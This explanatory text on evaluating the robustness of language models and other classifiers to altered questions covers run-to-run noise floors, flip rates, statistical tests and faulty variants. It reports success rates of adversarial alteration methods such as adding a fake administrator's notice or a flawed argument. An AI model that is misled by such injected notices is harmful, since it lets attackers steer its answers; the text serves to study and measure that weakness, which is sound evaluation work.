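Answers can change even when the question stays the same. Jia and Liang saw this when they tested people on passages with added distracting sentences. Three crowdworkers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. These answers averaged an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages and 89.2 with one distracting sentence chosen at random, a loss of 3.4 points. Under AddSent, which tries up to five sentences and keeps the worst result, the average was 79.5, a loss of 13.1 points.

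Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger loss to mistakes unrelated to the added sentences. If five groups of people read the same unaltered passage, one group might well answer incorrectly, and worst-of-five scoring would count only that group's answer. They therefore consider the 3.4-point loss more meaningful.

The same thing happens to machines. Suppose a system answers a question wrongly in 2% of runs, whatever the wording. The chance of at least one wrong answer in five runs is

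1 − 0.98^5 = 0.096

An attacker who tried five harmless variants of each question would therefore seem to succeed on 9.6% of the questions, and one who tried twenty would seem to succeed on 33%. The inflation is smaller if the errors are concentrated in a few questions. If the 2% comes entirely from 4% of the questions, which the system gets right half the time, only 3.9% of all questions will fail at least once in five runs.

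Lan and colleagues measured this inflation by sending Jev each unaltered request eight times, using only items that Jev had first answered correctly. Across 16 groups of tasks, the share of items with at least one wrong answer ranged from 0% to 10%. The share was highest for questions about security incidents, where Jev gave at least one wrong answer on 3 of 30 items. When the same 30 items were each paraphrased four ways, Jev answered at least one paraphrase wrong on 4 of them, before the paraphrases were checked for validity. Without the reruns, rewording would have seemed to cause a 13% failure rate.

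### Why the same question gets different answers

The most familiar cause of chance changes is sampling, in which the model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

Even then, the answers can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identical requests get different outputs mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it.

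A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, but it can decide between two tokens that are almost equally probable, and that choice then affects the rest of the answer. In a GSM8K example from *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026), a model gave the correct answer, 26, in three runs. When Rane turned on a time-saving feature that in theory leaves the output unchanged, the model wrote the same text for the first 46% of the answer, then added one word to a sentence and gave the final answer as 13.

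The third cause is the grader. A language model used as a grader can mark the same answer right one time and wrong the next.

### Which measures chance affects most

Suppose someone reruns the 1,000-question test without altering anything, and the system loses 20 correct answers and repairs 20 wrong ones:

| Measure | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|
| **Drop in accuracy** | 0 points |
| **Flip rate** | 40/1,000 = 4% |
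| **Attack success rate** | 20/800 = 2.5% |
| **Strict accuracy** | 78% (clean accuracy is 80%) |
| **Best-case accuracy** | 82% |

Losses and repairs tend to balance because they are equally likely. If a system answers a question correctly with probability p on each run, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of the reverse. Losses and repairs therefore largely cancel in average accuracy, where 40 random changes typically leave an imbalance of about six answers, or 0.6 points. The flip rate counts both, so each question contributes 2p(1 − p). This is the question's noise floor, the rate at which its result changes when the same input is run again. It is zero for a question the system always gets right or always gets wrong, and reaches 50% when p is one half.

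Chance especially affects an attack success rate (ASR) because the rate includes only questions the system initially answered correctly. Some of those answers were correct by luck, and on a rerun they can only stay correct or become wrong.

Requiring more than one wrong answer reduces false successes. With a 2% error rate per run, counting a single wrong answer in three runs produces a false success 5.9% of the time, while requiring two wrong answers lowers this to 0.12%. Hu and colleagues used this two-out-of-three rule for Jev, whose noise floor was only 0.17%. The rule does little for a question the system gets right half the time, which still produces a false success half the time.

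### Measuring the noise floor

Rane measured how much of this variation remains with sampling turned off. Rane ran Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small language model, at zero temperature on a single graphics card. The model answered 3,380 items: arithmetic problems from GSM8K, competition mathematics from MATH-500, MMLU questions and two sets of programming tasks. Programs graded all the answers, and no grade changed when Rane regraded 10,140 saved outputs.

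Rane ran the same reference setup five times. Three runs differed only in a software restart, and two received the same requests in a different order. Nine more runs each changed one feature of the software. Seven of these features, such as reusing earlier calculations, would leave the output unchanged if the arithmetic were exact. The other two use 8 bits per number instead of 16 to store either the model's weights or its cache, which holds its calculations about the text so far.

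Rane then repeated everything with batch-invariant kernels. Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics card, and the batch-invariant kind always add numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. These were the results:

| What changed | Changed texts | Changed results | Change in accuracy (points) | Changed results with batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
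| **Restart only** | 24.6% | 1.38% | not applicable | 0% |
| **Order of requests** | 29.0% | 1.72% | +0.22 | 0% |
| **Seven "exact" features** | 28.5–31.0% | 1.47–1.78% | −0.23 to +0.42 | 0% |
| **8-bit cache** | 54.2% | 3.36% | +0.13 | 3.91% |
| **8-bit weights** | 55.4% | 3.38% | −0.29 | 3.43% |

The 8-bit cache changed about twice as many results as reordering the requests did, but accuracy hardly moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Compared with the first reference run, 63 items became right and 61 became wrong, so an accuracy test would not have detected these changes.

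Rane fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before the main runs. By those rules, three of the seven "exact" features changed more results than restarting did, but so did both runs that differed only in the order of the requests. None of the seven features clearly exceeded the floor that Rane calculated from the reordered runs. A restart keeps the requests in the same order, so it leaves out some of the variation that a working service would have.

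Rane also tested an automatic check that rejects a new setup if its share of changed results is clearly more than 0.5 points above the noise floor. Rane treated each of the three restarted runs in turn as the new setup and used the other two to set the floor. The check should have passed all three, but it rejected one. The two runs that set the floor in that case happened to differ on only 25 items (0.74%), while the rejected run differed from them on about 53 and 62 items, an average of 1.70%, or 0.96 points above the floor. Rane recommends using either at least three reference runs or batch-invariant kernels, which removed the noise completely but made generation about 4% slower.

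Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found floors that were just as uneven. They tested two models that choose from fixed options on 2,400 questions. Restarting the software changed between 0 and 22 answers, depending on the model, the software and the number format. For one heavily compressed model, the count ranged from 4 to 22, depending on which two of three identically configured runs they compared. But the number of its answers that differed from the uncompressed model's varied by no more than two across the same three runs.

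Even if none of the 2,400 answers change, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of changed answers extends from zero to 0.15%.

The share of answers that change by chance also depends on the questions. In Rane's experiment, reordering the requests changed about 6% of results on MATH-500, where answers are long and one different token has many chances to change the result, but less than 0.5% on MMLU. A rate measured on one benchmark is therefore not much use on another.

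It's also important to check that a published measure of noise compares repeated answers to the same question. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in blanks. Changing the number format barely affected the accuracy of one model, LLaDA, on a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. The paper contrasts this with a "sample-level" standard deviation of 0.44, but that figure mostly reflects the model getting some questions right and others wrong. A model with the same 73.5% accuracy that never changed an answer would also have a standard deviation of √(0.735 × 0.265) = 0.44. The paper's flip rates are more informative because they compare answers to the same question under different settings.

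### How much of a flip rate is noise?

The obvious correction is to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate. For Rane's 8-bit cache, this lowers the rate from 3.36% to about 1.65%, so reordering the requests alone would have changed roughly half as many answers.

The subtraction has a precise meaning if the altered questions have been rerun as well. Write p for the chance of a correct answer to the clean question and r for the chance of a correct answer to the variant. If the runs are independent, then

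chance of a flip = p(1 − r) + r(1 − p) = average of the two noise floors + (p − r)²

Suppose an alteration lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 70%. One clean run and one altered run will then differ 34% of the time. Two runs of the same text will differ 18% of the time for the clean question and 42% for the variant. These noise floors average 30%, so most of the flips would be expected between two runs of the same text. The remaining 4 points are the square of the 20-point drop (0.2² = 0.04). Subtracting only the clean floor would leave 16 points instead of 4, because the alteration also made the answer less certain.

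Subtracting the floor can underestimate how many answers the alteration would change in a system without noise. Rane's 8-bit cache changed 3.91% of results when the floor was zero, but the excess over the floor under ordinary conditions was only 1.65 percentage points. This is probably because many of the affected answers were close calls. Ordinary rounding noise already changes some of these, so the floor includes them, but when the arithmetic is fixed, only the cache can change them.

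### The correction for repeated answers

Zhang and colleagues, who put meaningless text in front of questions, corrected both of their measures for chance: Instability (the average size of the change per question) and Worst-tail Degradation (the average fall on the worst-affected tenth). To estimate the correction, they used a method called the bootstrap, which creates imaginary experiments by drawing repeatedly from real data:

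1. Take a question's twenty results without added text.
2. Draw from them at random to make an imaginary set of clean results. The same result can come up more than once.
3. Draw ten more sets from the same twenty results, to stand for the ten pieces of added text.
4. Do this for every question, and calculate both measures as if the experiment were real.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times and average the results.

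All the imaginary results come from clean runs, so any change between them is due to chance. The researchers subtracted the averages, called noise floors, from the observed values.

The size of the correction varied greatly. On MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for 1.8 of the 10.2 points of Instability observed for Mistral Large 3 and 2.2 of the 4.6 points for GPT-5.5. On GPQA, it accounted for 5.3 of the 6.6 points (80%) for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

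Worst-tail Degradation needs a larger correction because it uses the same data to choose the worst questions and to measure how bad they are. For example, a system might have a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, with or without added text. If a researcher runs each question twenty times clean and twenty times altered, its two scores will typically differ by about 16 points by chance. The hundred questions with the largest drops will have an average drop of about 28 points, even though the added text has no effect. They are in the worst tenth because their clean runs were lucky, their altered runs were unlucky, or both. If the researcher tested the same hundred questions again, the average drop would be about zero.

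The remedy is to choose the questions with one set of runs and measure them with another. Zhang and colleagues did this as a check. They split each question's clean runs into two random halves and did the same with its altered runs. They used the first halves to find the tenth of questions with the largest falls, and the second halves to measure how far those questions had fallen. Then they swapped the halves, averaged the two results, and repeated the procedure for 200 random splits. These are some of the results for Worst-tail Degradation, in points:

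| Model and benchmark | Observed | Noise floor | After subtraction | Split-sample check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro** | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| **Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro** | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| **gpt-oss-120b, GPQA** | 26.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| **GPT-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam** | 12.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Half of GPT-5.5's observed degradation was noise, but the rest remained in the check (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 18.4 points). The split-sample figure was higher than the subtracted one in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark (all but the last row of the table), so subtraction seems to remove slightly too much. Subtraction assumes that chance affects which questions fall in the worst tenth as much as it would if the added text had no effect. But when some questions really do get much worse, they fill many of those places, so chance has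 less effect.

The split-sample figure is probably also too low. A ranking based on half the runs is less reliable, so the selection will leave out some of the questions that are truly worst affected.

### Unsteady graders

A grader that marks 1% of answers wrongly at random will produce a flip rate of about 2% even if every answer stays the same, because either of the two marks can be wrong.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how consistent language models are as judges. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. At zero temperature, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

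The paper calls this share a flip rate, but two single verdicts disagree more often than that. If a judge prefers one answer 86% of the time and the other 14%, two verdicts will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts helps, but it took 11 verdicts to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average.

These rates are probably much higher than those of a grader that compares an answer with a reference. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which are hard to rank, whereas it's usually clear whether an answer such as "Tommy Morgan" matches the reference. The order of the two answers was also random each time, so some of the changes came from a preference for whichever answer was first.

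Researchers can measure their grader's noise by saving the system's answers and grading them again, since any change in the marks must come from the grader. Zhang and colleagues' correction already covers this kind of noise, since a language model graded the repeated clean answers as well as the altered ones.

### Did accuracy really fall?

In the original four-cell table, the system lost 70 answers and repaired 50. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, shows how easily chance could have produced this imbalance. With L lost answers and R repaired ones, the statistic is

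(L − R)² / (L + R) = (70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33

If the alteration had no overall effect on accuracy, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a loss or a repair. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would then be about 7% by the test's standard approximation (p ≈ 0.07), or about 8% by an exact binomial calculation. Both are above the usual 5% threshold, so the two-point drop could well be due to chance.

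A confidence interval shows the same uncertainty in points of accuracy. For N questions, the standard error of the drop is approximately

√(L + R − (L − R)²/N) / N

which is 1.1 points here. The 95% interval is therefore 2 ± 2.1 points, from a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 4.1. Without the pairing, a researcher who had only the two accuracies would get a wider interval, from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 5.6.

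A drop of a given size is less likely to be due to chance when fewer answers changed. If the system had lost 20 answers and repaired none, accuracy would have fallen by the same two points, but the statistic would be 20 and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it had lost 220 and repaired 200, the statistic would be 0.95 and p would be about 0.33.

McNemar's test can't show whether 120 changed answers exceed the noise floor, because it only tests whether gains and losses are balanced. Rerunning a noisy system might produce 60 of each, and so might altering a perfectly steady one. The test gives the same result in both cases. Rane's 8-bit cache produced 63 gains and 61 losses, which gave a p-value of 0.93, although the cache changed about twice as many results as reordering did.

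Estimating how many answers changed by chance requires at least one more run of the unaltered questions, and preferably several. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, a rerun changes 40 results and the alteration changes 120. The excess is 80 results, or 8 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher can draw 1,000 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the two flip rates on that sample. After repeating this a few thousand times, the researcher can take the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval for the excess. Each sample uses the same questions for both rates, so a question that is unstable in both comparisons doesn't distort the difference.

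Blagojevich and Sunderland used this method on their 2,400 questions. In the smaller of their two models, one form of 8-bit compression changed 51 answers, while restarting the uncompressed model changed none. The difference was 2.1 percentage points (interval 1.5 to 2.7). Another form of 8-bit compression changed 21 answers, but restarting a 4-bit version of the model changed 20, and the interval for that difference included zero.

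## Does the altered question still have the same correct answer?

Suppose a rule that deletes short words turns "Which of these is not a metal?" into "Which of these is a metal?" A system that answers the new question correctly gets no credit, because the reference answer is still the one for the original question. A variant is faulty if the original reference answer is no longer right for it. Both aggregate and per-question methods count a correct answer to a faulty variant as a mistake, but this lowers worst-case scores much more than averages.

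Take a system that answers 80% of the clean questions correctly and never changes its answer to a valid variant. Each question has ten variants, 2% of all variants are faulty, and the system gives the faulty ones the answer that fits their new meaning. If the faults are spread at random, the chance that a question has at least one is

1 − 0.98^10 = 0.183

| Measure | No faulty variants | 2% faulty variants |
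|---|---|---|
| **Average accuracy on the variants** | 80% | 78.4% |
| **Performance drop rate** | 0% | 2% |
| **Strict accuracy** | 80% | 65.4% |
| **Attack success rate (best of ten tries)** | 0% | 18.3% |

The average is off by less than two points, but the attack success rate (ASR) makes nearly a fifth of the system's correct answers look fragile when none of them are. If the faults were concentrated in 2% of the questions, the ASR would be only 2%. Rerunning the test wouldn't expose the problem, because the system would give the same "wrong" answers every time.

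A search for harmful variants tends to find the faulty ones. The program only looks for answers that differ from the reference, and against a good system the easiest way to get one is to change what the question asks. Let f be the share of variants that are faulty and a the success rate of valid variants. If every faulty variant succeeds, then

faulty share of successes = f / (f + (1 − f) × a)

The more robust a system is, the larger the share of its apparent failures that comes from faulty variants. If 2% of variants are faulty, they account for 9% of apparent failures when valid variants make the system fail 20% of the time, and 67% when valid variants make it fail 1% of the time.

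### Same meaning or same answer

Many checks test whether a variant has the same meaning as the original, which isn't quite the same as having the same correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. More often, the meaning changes slightly and the answer stays the same. When Tran had a language model compare altered texts with the originals, the model often rejected variants that only added a persona or an emotional appeal before the question.

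The result can depend heavily on the criterion. For word-level changes such as typos and dropped words, Tran's judge found the same meaning in 74% of comparisons. *Brittlebench* instead checks whether the original reference answer still holds and whether the question still has the information needed to reach it. Using that criterion, GPT-5 rejected only 5 of 2,400 variants with typos, deleted words, merged words or split words. The rejected variants had edits to critical words, such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. The texts and judges also differed, so the criterion may not explain the whole gap.

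The rate of 5 in 2,400 is probably too low. Three experts reviewed a sample of these variants, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 rejected almost none of the variants, the experts must have rejected several percent of those they reviewed, unless their sample was unusual.

### How researchers check variants

Jia and Liang added sentences instead of paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They checked the sentences that crowdworkers had approved by reading 100 cases in which an added sentence had made one system fail. In one case, the sentence could be read as answering the question because the program had replaced "Muslim" with the closely related "Islamic". Seven other sentences had minor grammatical errors. Failures are the right cases to check because faulty variants are more common there, but one fault in 100 is still consistent with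 a true rate of up to about 5%.

People's answers to the altered questions are further evidence. When crowdworkers answered the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the systems.

Reading every variant is expensive, so most large studies rely on programs. Faghih and colleagues used this procedure for their paraphrases:

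1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question, following a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone".
2. A program counts the words the two versions share and divides by the length of the shorter one. It discards the paraphrase if the result is 0.8 or more.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two versions ask for the same thing.
4. A smaller model estimates whether each version follows from the other, and both estimates must exceed 0.75. Testing both directions helps to catch paraphrases that drop a condition or add one.

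The second step checks only that the wording is different enough. "Which city is the capital of France?" shares five words with the six-word question "What is the capital of France?", so its overlap is 0.83. The filter would discard it, even though it is a good paraphrase. "What is the capital of Germany?" has the same overlap. The later steps are meant to distinguish the two.

Five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs of questions, and their verdicts matched the procedure's in 98.0% of cases for TruthfulQA, 96.9% for SimpleQA, 94.6% for MATH-500 and 92.4% for GSM8K. In the follow-up study *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that these percentages measure agreement between the annotators and the procedure. They therefore don't show how often two people would disagree about the same pair.

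Even a 92.4% approval rate could be too low for strict scoring. If the annotators saw only paraphrases that had passed the filters, as the follow-up suggests, they rejected 7.6% of the filtered GSM8K paraphrases. With eight paraphrases per question and rejections spread at random, 47% of the questions would have at least one rejected paraphrase. But GPT-4.1's results varied across the wordings of only 15% of the GSM8K questions, and a model that good should have given a different answer whenever a paraphrase changed the correct one. So either most of the rejected paraphrases kept the original answer, or they were concentrated in a few questions.

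GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which is another weakness because a model may overlook its own misreadings. The follow-up study used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, and agreement with people ranged from 96.9% to 98.0% on the three benchmarks it checked.

Model judges can also make obvious mistakes. In one of Tran's examples, "What is the capital of France" was rewritten to begin "Why did the capital of France", and the judge rated the meaning as unchanged. Tran therefore also tested the judge on alterations that were meant to change the meaning. The judge rated 15% of those as having the same meaning, compared with 67% of the alterations meant to preserve it. The testing also exposed two defects in the program that makes the variants.

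### What review does to an attack success rate

For *JevAdvBench*, Hu and colleagues reviewed 7,802 variants and kept 5,586. Changing the order of the options can't change the answer, so those variants needed only a mechanical check. For most of the others, a language model gave three verdicts and the majority decided. This first stage was lenient, so the researchers applied stricter rules to every variant that had fooled at least one of the models they tested. They removed a variant at this stage only if a model from another company confirmed the verdict.

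The review removed 890 variants in the first stage and 1,191 in the stricter one. A simple rule removed another 135, in which a supposedly wrong new option repeated the correct one. These are the results for some of the twelve methods:

| Method | Variants kept | ASR before review | ASR after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding options that are nearly correct** | 18.8% | 38.4% | 8.3% |
| **Replacing words with synonyms** | 69.5% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
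| **Changing characters** | 73.4% | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| **Adding irrelevant background** | 43.0% | 75.9% | 67.4% |
| **Adding a flawed argument** | 69.3% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| **Adding a fake administrator's notice** | 89.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| **All twelve methods** | 71.6% | 55.1% | 46.3% |

As the formula predicts, faulty variants inflated the success rates of weak methods most. Before the review, adding nearly correct options seemed more effective than replacing words with synonyms. After the review, it was slightly less effective, because most of its successes had come from added options that were actually correct. Adding background text also often produced faulty variants, because the text tended to include facts relevant to the question. But this method worked so well on valid variants that its success rate fell by only 8.5 points.

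The reviewed rates are still uncertain. Only variants that had fooled a model went through the stricter stage, so removing one by mistake usually discards a real success and lowers the ASR. As a check, another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled 52 of the successful attacks. The stricter verdicts matched its labels in only 74% of cases, and the confirmations matched in 65%. These cases were difficult and Claude's labels may be wrong, but the true overall rate could plausibly be several points higher or lower than 46.3%.

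Earlier studies of text classifiers had found the same problem. Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, one of which replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a film review. People rated whether the altered reviews kept their meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". The averages for the two attacks were 3.28 and 2.70. With stricter limits on word choice and a grammar check, one attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. This attack had seemed more successful than the other only because its rules were looser, and the other attack's search worked better when both followed the same rules.

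People who alter texts by hand also sometimes change the correct answer. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people fooled a sentiment classifier on about half of the texts they tried. Independent readers found that only 58% of those successful examples still had the original sentiment, so the valid success rate was closer to 29%.

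### Filters that are too strict

A filter can also discard variants that are difficult but fair. A model judge may misread the same unusual phrasing that the system misreads, and reject the variant. The test then loses cases that expose real errors, and the system looks more robust than it is. The stricter limits probably removed some valid successes, so the fall from over 80% to under 20% doesn't show that three quarters of the original successes were faulty.

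The GSM8K paraphrases give a rough idea of how many fair variants a strict judge can discard. Faghih and colleagues started with an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question. When they also required GPT-5.4-mini's approval, 4.37 were left, so the second judge removed about four per question. If annotators would have rejected 7.6% of the original set, only about 0.6 paraphrases per question were faulty, and at least five out of six of those removed were fair by the annotators' standard.

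GPT-5 was more selective as a second judge, leaving 7.30 paraphrases per question. Its filter lowered GPT-4.1's flip rate from 3.1% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.4-mini's filter lowered it only to 2.7% despite removing far more paraphrases. GPT-5 was probably better at finding the faulty ones. For the weakest Qwen model, the rate rose slightly from 17.7%, to 18.8% under one filter and 19.2% under the other. The researchers' general conclusion that many results change while accuracy stays nearly the same holds under all three filters. However, a sizable part of the strongest models' apparent instability may have come from faulty paraphrases.

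Strict accuracy tends to rise when there are fewer variants, even if they are removed at random. Researchers can therefore check a filter's effect by randomly removing the same number of variants and comparing the scores. They can also have people read a sample of the discarded variants to find wrongly rejected ones, which they would miss by reading only the accepted variants.

### Changes that should alter the answer

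Some systems have the opposite fault and keep their answer when the question has changed. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) studied this in a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. One passage says that the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, the model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

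A program searched for such questions by replacing names with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech, until the model gave its original answer with a higher probability than before. The largest search using name changes succeeded on 54.7% of the questions the model had answered. Word changes succeeded on up to 95%.

These tests also need a validity check, but here a variant is faulty if the answer has *not* changed. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each type. Of the name changes, 84% were well-formed questions that had a different answer or none. One asked when Tuvalu, instead of the United States, withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. Only 51% of the word changes were valid, while 24% made no sense, 15% still had the original answer and 10% had faulty grammar. If those shares hold for all the attacks, the valid success rates are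 about 46% for names and 48% for words, so most of the apparent difference between the two methods came from invalid questions.

A self-consistency score only compares answers with each other, so BERT would score better for answering "San Mateo" both times. Faulty variants in an ordinary robustness test also favor systems that overlook changes of meaning, even when the test checks answers against a reference. In the example with 2% faulty variants, the careful system had an ASR of 18.3%, but a system that overlooked every change of meaning would have kept the reference answers and had an ASR of zero.

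Jia and Liang's distracting sentences also exploit this insensitivity, since they work when a system fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares many of its words. When Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on questions with changed names, labeled as unanswerable, its F1 on AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3, and the success rate of the name changes fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. But the model also became more reluctant to answer. Its accuracy on ordinary unanswerable questions rose from 76.0% to 80.7%, while its F1 on answerable ones fell from 77.1 to 72.2, a drop that a test made up only of changed questions would not have shown.

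Newer models have a similar weakness. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, the stronger models coped well with superficial changes that kept the meaning. But every model did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that there wasn't one.

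## Do the two methods rank systems differently?

Someone choosing between two systems mainly needs to know which one is better. A measure that is off by the same amount for both still ranks them correctly, so different scores matter less than different rankings. Aggregate and per-question methods usually give similar rankings when both scores depend on how many questions a system originally got right. When one method measures only how many correct answers stayed correct, its ranking can be the exact reverse of the other's.

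### Accuracy and robustness in opposite orders

In *Are VQA Systems RAD?*, Rosenberg, Gat and colleagues (2021) found such a reversal among systems that answer questions about images. They turned questions about color, number and kind into yes-or-no questions, so that "What color is the vehicle?" became "Is the color of the vehicle red?" About half of the new questions named the wrong color, number or kind, so the correct answer was no. These alterations aren't answer-preserving, because the answer changes from "red" to "yes", but a system that can recognize that the vehicle is red should be able to answer both versions.

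Their measure is Robustness to Augmented Data (RAD):

RAD = questions answered correctly in both versions / questions answered correctly in the original version

This is the retention rate from the four-cell table, applied to pairs of questions with different answers. The researchers also calculated it for ordinary rephrasings written by people, which do keep the answer. They tested three systems on VQA-CP, a benchmark whose most common answers differ between the training and test questions, so that a system can't succeed by repeating what it saw most often:

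| System | Accuracy | RAD, color | RAD, number | RAD, kind | RAD, rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RUBi** | 46.7% | 64.9% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| **LMH** | 53.7% | 1.0% | 22.8% | 50.1% | 75.0% |
| **CSS** | 58.5% | 0.9% | 11.7% | 40.0% | 68.9% |

CSS had the highest accuracy and the lowest RAD in every column, while RUBi had the lowest accuracy and the highest RAD.

The scores of about 1% on color are far worse than guessing. A system that answered yes every time would get about half of the altered questions right, so CSS and LMH must have answered nearly all of them with something other than yes or no. In one of the paper's examples, a system answered "green" when asked whether a blender was yellow. The benchmark contains very few yes-or-no questions about color, so this failure hardly affected overall accuracy.

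The two measures agreed more closely for four systems trained on the ordinary version of the benchmark. VisualBERT had the highest RAD on all three kinds of yes-or-no question, and its accuracy of 65.6% was only 0.3 points below the best.

Rosenberg and colleagues also tested whether RAD helps to predict how a system will cope with a new kind of alteration. They trained 45 versions of LMH, removing between 10% and 99% of one type of question from the training data each time. They then used results on three kinds of alteration to predict each version's accuracy on a fourth, and repeated this with each kind as the target. These are the average shares of the variation that each set of predictors explained (R²), with the standard deviation over the four tests:

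| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| **Accuracy on the original questions** | 0.829 ± 0.237 |
| **RAD** | 0.899 ± 0.133 |
| **Accuracy and RAD in both directions** | 0.917 ± 0.117 |

"Both directions" means that the last row also includes the share of correctly answered altered questions whose originals were also answered correctly. Extra predictors always improve the fit a little, but with 45 data points two useless ones would add only about 0.01, much less than the 0.088 gained here. The wide spreads are a bigger problem, because there were only four tests and their results varied a lot. For BUTD, one of the systems trained on the ordinary benchmark, RAD added little because the task was much easier, and all the predictors together explained 99.5% of the variation.

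Newer systems still get some questions wrong after answering them correctly in another format. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, took image questions that a model had answered correctly in its own words and asked them again as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a general benchmark of questions about images, all three model families they tested failed at least one of the new versions more than 15% of the time. The models had the most trouble with questions about counting and spatial relations.

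### Paraphrasing mostly preserves the order

Rankings are usually much more stable when researchers only reword the questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each question five times. They made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one wording of each question, then compared the scores with accuracy on the original.

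On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the reworded tests, five did about the same and one did better. A model counted as "about the same" if its original score fell within the middle half of the 1,000 scores. MMLU has so many questions that this range is probably no more than a few tenths of a point wide, so a model could count as worse after a very small drop.

The rankings hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order, leaving ties aside. The reworded tests included some original wordings, which makes the rankings slightly more alike. The models' average accuracies also ranged widely, from 24% to 87%. A model at 87% will beat one at 40% in almost any wording, but a buyer is more likely to be choosing between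 two models with similar scores, which are the most likely to swap places.

Both rankings are aggregate, since they use accuracy before and after rewording. Lunardi and colleagues also measured how often each model chose the same option for all six wordings of a question, whether or not it was correct. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51).

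The negative correlation may come largely from a few models whose answers barely depended on the questions. Six of the smaller models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, so they were probably choosing the same option number every time. A ranking by consistency alone would put such models first.

Faghih and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because they include both kinds of measure for 13 models. On TruthfulQA, ranking the models by average accuracy over all the wordings, instead of accuracy on the original wording, reverses one of the 78 pairs of models. Ranking them by strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer to every wording of a question, also reverses only one pair. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Qwen 3 8B by 52.3% to 47.4% on the original wording, but Qwen led by 31.9% to 29.8% on strict accuracy. Even ranking by the share of correct answers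 lost, which gives a model no credit for its original accuracy, reverses only six pairs. Faghih and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the original wording is still a sound basis for comparing models, apart from occasional swaps.

One of those swaps is on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini on the original questions (19.8% versus 15.7%) but had slightly lower strict accuracy (7.6% versus 8.4%). The strict scores differ by only about eight questions out of more than 1,000, which could easily be chance. But GPT-4o also lost 31.9% of its correct answers when its results on the paraphrased questions were combined by majority vote, compared with 16.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and that difference is too large to be chance. GPT-4o left 55.8% of the original questions unattempted, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. A question's wording probably often determined whether GPT-4o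 tried to answer it.

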